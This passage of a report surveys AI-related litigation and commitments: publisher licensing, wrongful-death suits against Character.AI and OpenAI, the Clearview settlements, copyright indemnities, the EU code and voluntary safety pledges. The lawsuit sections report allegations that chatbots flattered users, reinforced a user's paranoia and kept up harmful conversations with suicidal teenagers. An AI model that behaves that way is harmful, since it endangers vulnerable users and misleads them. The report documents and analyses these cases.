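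Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, claiming that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Reddit had forbidden it. The suit relies on Reddit's terms of use and related state-law claims. Reddit has also sued Perplexity, accusing it of getting posts through companies that scraped them from Google's search results. A judge largely refused to dismiss the Perplexity case in July 2026, and another let most of the claims against Anthropic proceed in September.

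These cases could matter even if courts accept fair use for training, because fair use is no defence to breach of contract. Anthropic's best reply may be that Reddit is using contract law to control copying that copyright law permits. A website owner that wins a contract claim could charge for text it doesn't own, including text that its authors would have given away.

### Who gets a deal

Large publishers in the United States and western Europe signed first. At the end of May 2026, Press Gazette listed 17 news publishers with OpenAI deals. Ten are based in the United States, three in Britain, and one each in Germany, France, Spain and Norway. The list did not yet include Folha.

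Madhav Chinnappa, who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. Google signs a few more, and Amazon and Microsoft have tried marketplaces. OpenAI's early deals outside English-speaking countries fit this description, but its recent ones fit less well. It signed two Indian groups in September 2026 and two more French ones, Groupe Figaro and the media division of the luxury company LVMH, in November.

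The Indian deals also allow a rough comparison between suing and staying out. The Indian Express had asked in January 2025 to join a local news agency's suit against OpenAI, while the Times of India had kept away. Both got licensing deals. The Times of India's publisher reportedly got the larger one, but that may be because it is bigger, so the comparison shows only that trying to sue did not stop the Indian Express from getting a deal.

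Danish publishers have tried to bargain as a group through DPCMO, which represents almost the whole national news industry, so OpenAI can't sign the biggest newspaper and ignore the rest. No Danish outlet had an OpenAI deal when the Reuters Institute reported on them. DPCMO announced a lawsuit in February 2026 after OpenAI declined to take part in mediation. The group has kept its members together, but so far they have earned nothing from OpenAI. Schibsted, which owns newspapers in Norway and Sweden, has a licensing deal with the company.

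Small publishers are at a disadvantage in licensing because negotiating with a weekly newspaper takes a developer's lawyers nearly as long as negotiating with a national one and brings in far less text. In the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* (2026), Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, said licensing is easier in music because a few companies own most of it.

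Collective schemes try to solve this. The News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, negotiated an opt-in licence with the AI company Bria for its 2,200 members. Those that opt in get half of the revenue from the use of their articles. ProRata, which builds search tools for publishers' websites, shares half of its revenue and has nearly 1,500 publications. A larger scheme, the RSL Collective, plans to offer AI companies one licence covering all its members, but it was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it. Half of a small company's revenue may be very little when divided among hundreds of newspapers, and these schemes would matter much more if OpenAI or Google used them.

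Publishers have also weakened their own position by leaving their sites open to AI crawlers. Press Gazette found that more than four in ten of the 100 biggest English-language news sites were not blocking them in February 2024. In May 2026 Dow Jones, News Corp's business news arm, changed its policy to refuse all bots it hasn't approved, saying it wanted to make AI companies negotiate. Google is harder to refuse. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, alleges in a suit against Google that it can't keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries and still appear normally in search results.

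### What partners gain

The surest benefit of these deals for publishers is money, which some have spent on journalism. Axios used its OpenAI funding to open four local newsrooms. Condé Nast's chief executive said the OpenAI deal would begin to make up for revenue lost as search engines sent fewer readers.

Most deals also promise credit and links, but chatbots have not always provided them accurately. In early 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and a licence did not guarantee accuracy. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, has a deal with OpenAI. Ten articles per publisher is a small sample,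 and the products have changed greatly since then, so the test is weak evidence of how accurately chatbots credit their partners today.

Even accurate links bring publishers readers only if users click them. In the Reuters Institute's research, a third of users said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the true share who click may be lower. A publisher that sells live news for a flat fee therefore risks losing more in subscriptions and advertising than it earns from the fee. A licence that pays by use reduces that risk, because the payments rise as more people read the answers instead of the articles.

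## Lawsuits over harm and privacy that change products

Parents suing over a child's death have nothing to license, unlike record labels and publishers, which would usually license the disputed material at the right price. A developer can compensate the parents, change its product or fight the case, so these suits are the most direct test of whether private deals make AI safer. The best-known are against Character.AI and OpenAI.

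### The claims and the defences

Families usually sue for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. To win on defective design, they must show that the product was unsafe, but not that the company was careless. The alleged defect may be that a chatbot doesn't check users' ages, or that it keeps up a romantic role-play with a child who mentions suicide. Failure to warn means the company didn't tell users or parents about a danger it knew of or should have known of. For negligence, the family must show that the company had a legal duty to take care and failed to. All three claims require proof that the company's product or conduct caused the harm, which is hard when a person may have had several reasons for taking their own life.

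The companies' main defence is free speech. The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as laws, because awarding damages over speech punishes it. Character.AI compared its case to failed suits over music, films and video games, as quoted in slides from a July legal talk, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The company also argued that it provides a service and that product liability law doesn't apply to services or ideas.

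Judge Anne Conway rejected most of this in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's Florida case against Character.AI. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the defendants hadn't explained how words assembled by a language model express anyone's message. She also held that the app is a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in a conversation. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling let the case continue without deciding who was right.

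Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticises both steps in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that strings of words are plainly speech, and that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot without describing what it writes. His second point is stronger, since a judge would struggle to separate "too affectionate" from the affectionate sentences. It works less well for age checks, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's replies. Goldman thought the First Amendment ruled out compulsory age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them for pornographic websites.

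Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post, still defeats many suits. In September 2026 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss a proposed class action over scam apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The law fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument for protection when a user wrote the character's description, but it did not make Section 230 a main defence against Garcia.

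### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play celebrities, cartoon figures, therapists and other roles. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Google hired them back in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a "Game of Thrones" character.

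Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. Within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer conversations away from "sensitive or suggestive content". It had developed the model in the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

Conway ruled in May 2025. She also allowed Garcia's claims against Google to proceed, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped to distribute it. This mattered for any settlement because Google could pay far more than a start-up. In September the same law firm filed three more suits, one for the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. Garcia and another mother, who used the name Jane Doe, testified to the Senate that month.

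On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, initially limiting them to two hours a day, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents Garcia, called the change "a step in the right direction", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

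The settlements came after that change. On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The defendants admitted no liability, and the terms are confidential. In a joint statement quoted in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the families' lawyers praised the steps the company had taken "over the past year", but the statement announced no new steps.

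Kentucky sued Character.AI the next day, becoming the first state to sue over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to Levine's *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). The families' settlements could not block these suits because the states were enforcing their own laws and had not given up any claims.

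Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put itself up for sale. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Disney, which had ordered the company to remove Disney characters a year earlier, agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property. The lawsuits probably contributed to the bankruptcy, but so did weak revenue, and the company had lost its founders and dozens of other employees to Google. The settlement amounts, which might show how much the lawsuits mattered, are secret.

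### OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes it as the first wrongful death suit against the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, because it already cut off conversations when users asked for copyrighted material. If they are right, the threat of copyright claims had led OpenAI to build a firmer safeguard than the risk to users had.

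On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve. A week later it promised parental controls, which it released on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also announced that it would estimate users' ages from how they use the service and apply stricter settings to those who seem to be under 18. It began to introduce this in January 2026. In February it removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the early suits, from ChatGPT.

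In court OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. A jury could take that number as proof that the safeguards worked or that the company could tell he was in danger.

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits in one day, for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued over her murder by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoia, and it wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards. Fortune (2025) described the case as the first to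 link a chatbot to a homicide and the first chatbot death suit against Microsoft.

A San Francisco judge joined 13 of the cases in one coordinated proceeding in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December it had 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the main disputes, as in Conway's Florida case, is whether product liability law applies. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside that law. Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court, where Judge Richard Seeborg let the case continue because the state cases might not resolve it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

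It is harder to decide what duty an AI developer has when the person harmed was not the user. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A broad duty to warn would push OpenAI to monitor private conversations and report more users to the police, including many who pose no danger.

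States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly claim that OpenAI deceived the public by calling its products safe. Their evidence includes the age rating OpenAI gave its app and its unkept pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that claims deception can often win penalties for a misleading statement without proving that it led to a particular death.

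### Which came first

Each of the main product changes came after a lawsuit, and most also came after some action by the government.

| Change | Announced | Earlier lawsuits | Government action around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's model for teenagers | December 2024 | Garcia, two Texas families | Texas opened an investigation that month |
| OpenAI's parental controls | September 2025 | Raine | 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in August |
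| OpenAI's age prediction | September 2025 | Raine | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, Senate hearing |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chats for under-18s | October 2025 | Garcia, two Texas families, three more in September | The same inquiry and hearing, a new Californian law, a Senate bill |
| OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | January 2026 | The 13 coordinated cases | 42 attorneys general wrote to companies about sycophancy in December |

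Character.AI's December 2024 model is the best evidence that lawsuits alone can change a product. The company developed it in the weeks after Garcia sued, and Texas announced its investigation too late to have prompted it. The Raine suit is a likely cause of OpenAI's parental controls, which the company promised a week later. But OpenAI can't have worked out its first list of safeguards on the day of the suit, so it must have been considering some of them already.

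The causes of Character.AI's age limit are much harder to separate. In the seven weeks before the company announced it, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven chatbot companies, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators proposed to ban such chatbots for minors. The company cited press reports and regulators' questions as its reasons and did not mention the lawsuits. The lawsuits also influenced the government, since Garcia told Congress about her case and Kentucky alleged many of the same defects.

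A company has reasons not to credit a lawsuit for a safety change, although the law reduces the risk of making the change. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that a product was defective, but California's courts do in strict liability cases. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco may therefore be able to use its new safeguards as evidence that safer designs were available.

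The January 2026 settlements probably did not cause any of the changes in the table, given the order of events. Character.AI had already removed open-ended chats for minors when it settled. The lawsuits, and possibly the prospect of a trial, produced the families' best result for other children, and the settlements ended that pressure.

### Whether the changes reduced harm

Ending open-ended chats probably reduced the time teenagers spent in the kind of conversation the families blame, at least among those who give their real age. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how Character.AI's young users fared before and after the change. In a January 2026 complaint, filed six weeks after the limit took effect, Kentucky alleged that children could get around it by entering a false birthdate, and that Stories, a new feature for under-18s, still produced explicit and violent scenes. The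 company may have improved its age checks since then.

Children may also have moved to other chatbots. Duffy cites a Pew survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they use a chatbot every day. A limit on one company's product can't protect a child who switches to another, and some alternatives may have weaker safeguards.

OpenAI has published more, based on its own measurements. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In its tests on over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, an updated model responded acceptably in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test conversations and wrote the standard for an acceptable response, and the figures don't show what happened to users.

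One of the October 2026 suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after these changes. The San Francisco Focal reports that his family alleges ChatGPT neither ended a conversation in which he asked whether to kill himself nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI had released its parental controls seven months before his death, but they work only if parents set them up, and Habib's father said the family had felt their son was safe. One case is not enough to tell whether such deaths became rarer after the changes.

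The rising number of suits is poor evidence too. The Raines sued four months after their son's death and Habib's father six months after. Many of the suits filed in 2026 therefore concern earlier versions of ChatGPT. Publicity and a few favourable rulings also lead more families to sue. Better evidence would be the rate of dangerous conversations before and after each change, measured by someone outside the company. OpenAI and Character.AI have the data but have not published it in a form that others can check.

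### Clearview AI

A privacy case against Clearview AI shows that private plaintiffs can win a lasting limit on a product when they bargain for one. Clearview collected billions of photos from websites and social media and built a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a faceprint, the set of measurements that identifies a face, and lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in Chicago in May 2020, together with groups representing people at particular risk from being identified, such as survivors of domestic violence.

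In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces from its search results.

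The ban had limited immediate effect. Clearview had already told the court in 2020 that it was ending its private accounts, and its lawyers said that the settlement required no material change to its business. But Clearview had made that promise under pressure and could have reversed it at any time. The settlement made it a duty that the ACLU can ask a court to enforce. It also restricts who can be a customer, which is easier to check than how well a chatbot responds to someone in distress.

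Clearview did not have to delete its database, and it can still sell to federal agencies and to the police in other states. A person in Ohio whose photo it scraped gained protection from private snooping, but government agencies can still use Clearview to identify them.

The later class action combined the claims of nearly everyone in the United States whose face was in Clearview's database, and the company didn't have the cash to settle them. In March 2025 Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved a settlement that gives the class a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million based on an estimated company value of $225 million. The class gets the money if Clearview is sold or lists its shares, or it can take a portion of the company's revenue instead.

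Attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the settlement put no meaningful limit on what Clearview does. The settlement also gives the people whose photos Clearview took a financial interest in its growth, because their stake is worth more as it sells more faceprint searches. The ACLU and its partners had wanted a restriction on Clearview and got one in their own settlement. The class naturally bargained for money, since it included millions of people with claims to damages and its lawyers earn a share of the recovery.

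### Secret terms and safety evidence

The Clearview settlements are public, but the Character.AI families' settlements are not, so nobody outside the cases knows what Google paid or whether Character.AI promised anything about its product. Unlike a class settlement, an individual settlement usually doesn't need a judge's approval. Judges generally must approve the settlement of a child's claim, but they consider whether it is fair to that child, not whether other children remain at risk.

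The families have reasons to want privacy too, and much of their evidence is already public. They hold the conversations between their children and the chatbots, which they can quote in their complaints. Garcia (2025) attached filings from her case to her Senate testimony. A settlement mostly conceals the company's evidence, such as internal tests and warnings from staff. Plaintiffs get these documents in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Judges often order them to keep the documents confidential unless a party uses them in open court.

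That gives a company a reason to pay more than the case itself is worth. Suppose it faces 33 similar suits with $10 million at stake in each, and the evidence at the first trial would raise its chance of losing each of the other 32 by ten percentage points. Avoiding that trial would then be worth an extra $32 million. Companies often settle when a trial is close. In January 2026 TikTok reached a deal hours before jury selection in the first trial over social media addiction, and Snap had settled confidentially a week earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026).

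Lawsuits can both reveal a danger and help conceal it, as happened with General Motors' faulty ignition switches. Lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2010 crash, discovered that GM had redesigned the switch without changing its part number. GM settled confidentially with the family in 2013 but did not recall the cars, which people were still driving, until 2014.

Some features of the chatbot cases make this kind of concealment harder. Lawyers in a coordinated proceeding usually share discovery, so if OpenAI settled with one family, the others would probably still have its documents. State attorneys general can demand records themselves and have less reason to accept secrecy. Florida, where Garcia sued, also has a law against agreements that conceal a public hazard, though it isn't clear that a chatbot would count as one. Arbitration, by contrast, can keep a dispute out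 of public view from the start. Doe (2025) told senators that Character.AI had pushed her family's case into arbitration, relying on terms her son accepted as a minor.

The secrecy of the families' settlements matters more because of Character.AI's bankruptcy, since the buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take over a business without most of its old liabilities. Outsiders don't know whether the settlements require the company to keep minors out of open-ended chats, or whether such a duty would bind a new owner.

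Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, dozens of attorneys general publicly told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and users' privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November TechSpot reported that 42 of them had moved to block a sale of users' chats. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval. The buyer will get adult users' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

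## Voluntary commitments made under legal pressure

Character.AI's age limit is only a voluntary commitment unless the company's secret settlements with the families require it. If they don't, the company's new owner could drop the limit without breaking a contract. In response to lawsuits or the prospect of regulation, other developers have promised to pay for copyright claims against their business customers, to stop collecting data from websites that ask them to, and to test their models and warn governments about dangers. The value of such a promise depends largely on whether the people who received it can act if the developer breaks it.

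### Copyright indemnities for customers

A company that publishes AI-generated text or pictures can face a copyright suit itself, because infringement doesn't require intent. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying users of its Copilot assistants against such claims. IBM made a similar promise later that month and Google in October, according to the legal website Mondaq. OpenAI followed in November. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic had joined them by the end of the year and that users of free versions generally get no protection.

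These promises are indemnities, like the one in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Suppose an advertising agency uses Claude through a paid business account to write a brochure, and a magazine sues the agency, claiming the brochure copies one of its articles. The agency must promptly tell Anthropic about the lawsuit and cooperate. Anthropic chooses the lawyers, runs the defence, and pays any judgment or any award under a settlement it approves. The agency can reasonably refuse a settlement that makes it admit wrongdoing.

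The same protection applies if the magazine sues the agency over Claude's training data. Anthropic's liability in most other disputes is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap does not apply to the indemnity. An agency that spent $5,000 on Claude could therefore be protected against a $500,000 judgment. A freelancer who wrote the same brochure on a personal Claude account would not be covered, because these terms apply only to business services.

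The agency could also lose its protection through its own conduct. Anthropic does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from any of the following:

- material the agency supplied, such as the magazine's article pasted into the prompt
- changes the agency made to Claude's text, or content from elsewhere that it combined with the text
- a use that the agency knew, or should have known, would infringe someone's rights
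- a trademark, if Claude's slogan turns out to belong to another company and the agency uses it in trade
- a patented invention described in Claude's output
- fraud, deliberate misconduct, or a breach of the law or of Anthropic's terms

The exclusion for what a customer "should have known" is the hardest to predict. An agency that asked for a close imitation of a well-known magazine article would probably lose its protection, but one that asked for something in the magazine's general style might not.

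Other developers indemnify customers only if they use safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose the indemnity if they turn off or ignore the company's filters and citation features. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets stricter conditions for companies that build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service. These companies must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test whether the product reproduces other people's material, and keep the results in case of a claim. If the product writes open-ended text, it must also block known protected passages and attempts to make the model break its rules.

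Microsoft's indemnity therefore affects products that Microsoft doesn't run. Its conditions mostly protect copyright owners, although the filter against evading the rules may prevent other misuse. None of these indemnities would pay a person whom a chatbot injured or defamed. OpenAI also excludes from its indemnity the Prompt-to-Voice tool, which creates synthetic voices from a written description. OpenAI forbids customers to copy a real person's voice without consent, but a customer that breaks this rule must pay for its own defence.

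### Why large developers can offer indemnities more cheaply

A large developer can predict its costs better than a small one. Suppose customers face one claim a year for every $1 billion of a developer's sales, and each claim costs $20 million. A developer with sales of $20 billion would pay for about 20 claims a year, at a total cost of $400 million, or 2% of sales, which it could add to its prices. A developer with sales of $20 million would have the same average cost of 2%, but it would face a claim only about once in 50 years, and that claim would cost a full year's sales.

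The small developer would have to keep cash in reserve, buy insurance or risk bankruptcy. Its customers would also put less value on its promise to defend them, because it couldn't pay if it went bankrupt. A large developer may save on lawyers, because it is often already defending how it trained its models in its own lawsuits.

A developer's size protects it less if all the claims come at once. An appeals court ruling against unlicensed training could expose thousands of customers of the same model to claims, and the large developer would then owe far more than its usual 2%. A small developer that trained only on licensed material would face much less risk from that ruling. So far, plaintiffs have mostly sued developers rather than their customers, so the indemnities have probably cost little.

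Legal risk created the demand for indemnities, but competition best explains why developers offered them so quickly. Five large companies did so within four months, mostly for paying customers. A developer that didn't offer one would have given corporate lawyers a reason to choose a rival.

### Promises to authors and website owners

Authors and website owners have less bargaining power than customers because they usually pay developers nothing. Developers most commonly promise them that crawlers will obey a site's robots.txt file. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler so that sites could block it. Blocking helps site owners, but it does not protect a novelist whose work appears on someone else's site or remove anything the crawler has already copied.

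In May 2024 OpenAI promised Media Manager, a tool that would let creators say whether the company could use their work for training. OpenAI aimed to have the tool ready by 2025 but missed that date. Authors had no contract with OpenAI that would have let them sue over the delay.

European authors are in a stronger position because the law lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025, independent experts published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they meet this and other duties. Its copyright chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has five measures.

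| Measure | What signatories promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Keep a written copyright policy and put someone in charge of it | They don't have to publish it |
| Lawful access | Crawlers won't bypass paywalls and will skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as large-scale pirates | It covers crawling, and perhaps not other ways of downloading |
| Opt-outs | Crawlers will obey robots.txt and other widely adopted signals | It doesn't extend to data that others scraped |
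| Outputs | Reasonable safeguards against copies of training material, and a ban on infringing uses | It sets no maximum failure rate |
| Complaints | A contact point, and a fair response in a reasonable time | The developer judges complaints about itself |

The promise about pirate sites seems to address the conduct that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, but it's unclear whether it would apply to a developer that downloaded a shadow library by torrent. The opt-out measure has a similar gap, since a developer can acquire a dataset that another organisation scraped. In both cases the developer would still have to obey copyright law.

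SCL (2025) reported that the Commission was still consulting in December 2025 on which signals signatories must recognise besides robots.txt. The code also encourages developers that run search engines to ensure that opting out of training doesn't hurt a site in search results. Publishers care a lot about their place in those results, but this provision is not one of the code's commitments.

### Who signed the EU code

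By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused. Announcing the decision, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the whole code but warned about unintended effects of the AI Act.

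Signing the EU code of practice makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other developers must demonstrate compliance in their own way, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and should expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories may also get smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Under the AI Act, the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

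A signatory that follows every measure in the code can still lose a copyright infringement case, and Jones Day (2025) pointed out that private suits were possible even before the Commission could impose fines. A signatory may withdraw at any time, although its duties under the Act would continue.

Regulation was clearly the main reason companies signed. The Commission asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025, the day before their duties began, and several of the largest announced their decisions in the last days of July. xAI's partial signature suggests that companies weighed each chapter separately. The Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

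### The White House pledges

The best evidence on whether developers keep promises to governments comes from the United States. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
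- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures
- report what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the companies had an interest in showing that one could wait. The administration created no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

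Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

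The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.3%. The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, averaging 92.2%, but that average includes companies that make no such content and got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make it averaged 83.9%.

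Protection of model weights had the lowest score. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (Wang and colleagues also report 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches their scores for individual companies.) Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored second lowest, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

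These scores measure what companies documented, which may differ from what they did. The security scores may be too low, because the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on reporting, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

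The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten, but they may have had larger safety teams and published more before they signed. Every company reported its models' abilities, which is also good marketing, while few could show costly precautions that customers never see. That pattern fits reputation and commercial interest better than a sense of obligation, although companies' secrecy about security explains some of it.

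### The Paris Call

The most recent promise of this kind is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

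The firmest commitment is to build ways to shut down models under the developers' control, including during training and internal use. Other commitments have more qualifications. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that allows no outside testing today could argue that it is keeping its word. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

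The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common risk limit beyond which a developer must stop. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak to be effective, according to Stanciuc. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, match each company's role and let the public check the results. The Paris Call promises a public collection of evaluation results in a standard format, which would help with checking, but a company could leave out anything it considered sensitive.

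Expected regulation and reputation are more likely reasons for these promises than any lawsuit. The text includes calls for a predictable regulatory framework and for liability rules that give AI companies legal certainty, so the companies stood to gain from joining the discussion. Google signed the EU code, which offers a definite legal benefit, but not the Paris Call, which offers none. This is only weak evidence that legal benefits motivate companies to sign, because Google had also signed the White House pledges in 2023 without any such benefit.

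### How a promise becomes binding

Putting a promise in a contract is the surest way to make it binding, but how long it lasts depends on the wording. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Under its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI cannot materially reduce a customer's protection for outputs without that customer's written consent.

Contract terms can also become less clear with little notice. Microsoft's terms used to name Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, among the products its copyright commitment covers. In a June 2026 update, Microsoft removed the paragraph naming it and did not mention the removal in its description of the changes, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Copilot Studio is still covered because another Microsoft page lists it, but customers now need two documents to show this.

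Consumer-protection law can apply to promises that appear in no contract. In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order that required it to keep them. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

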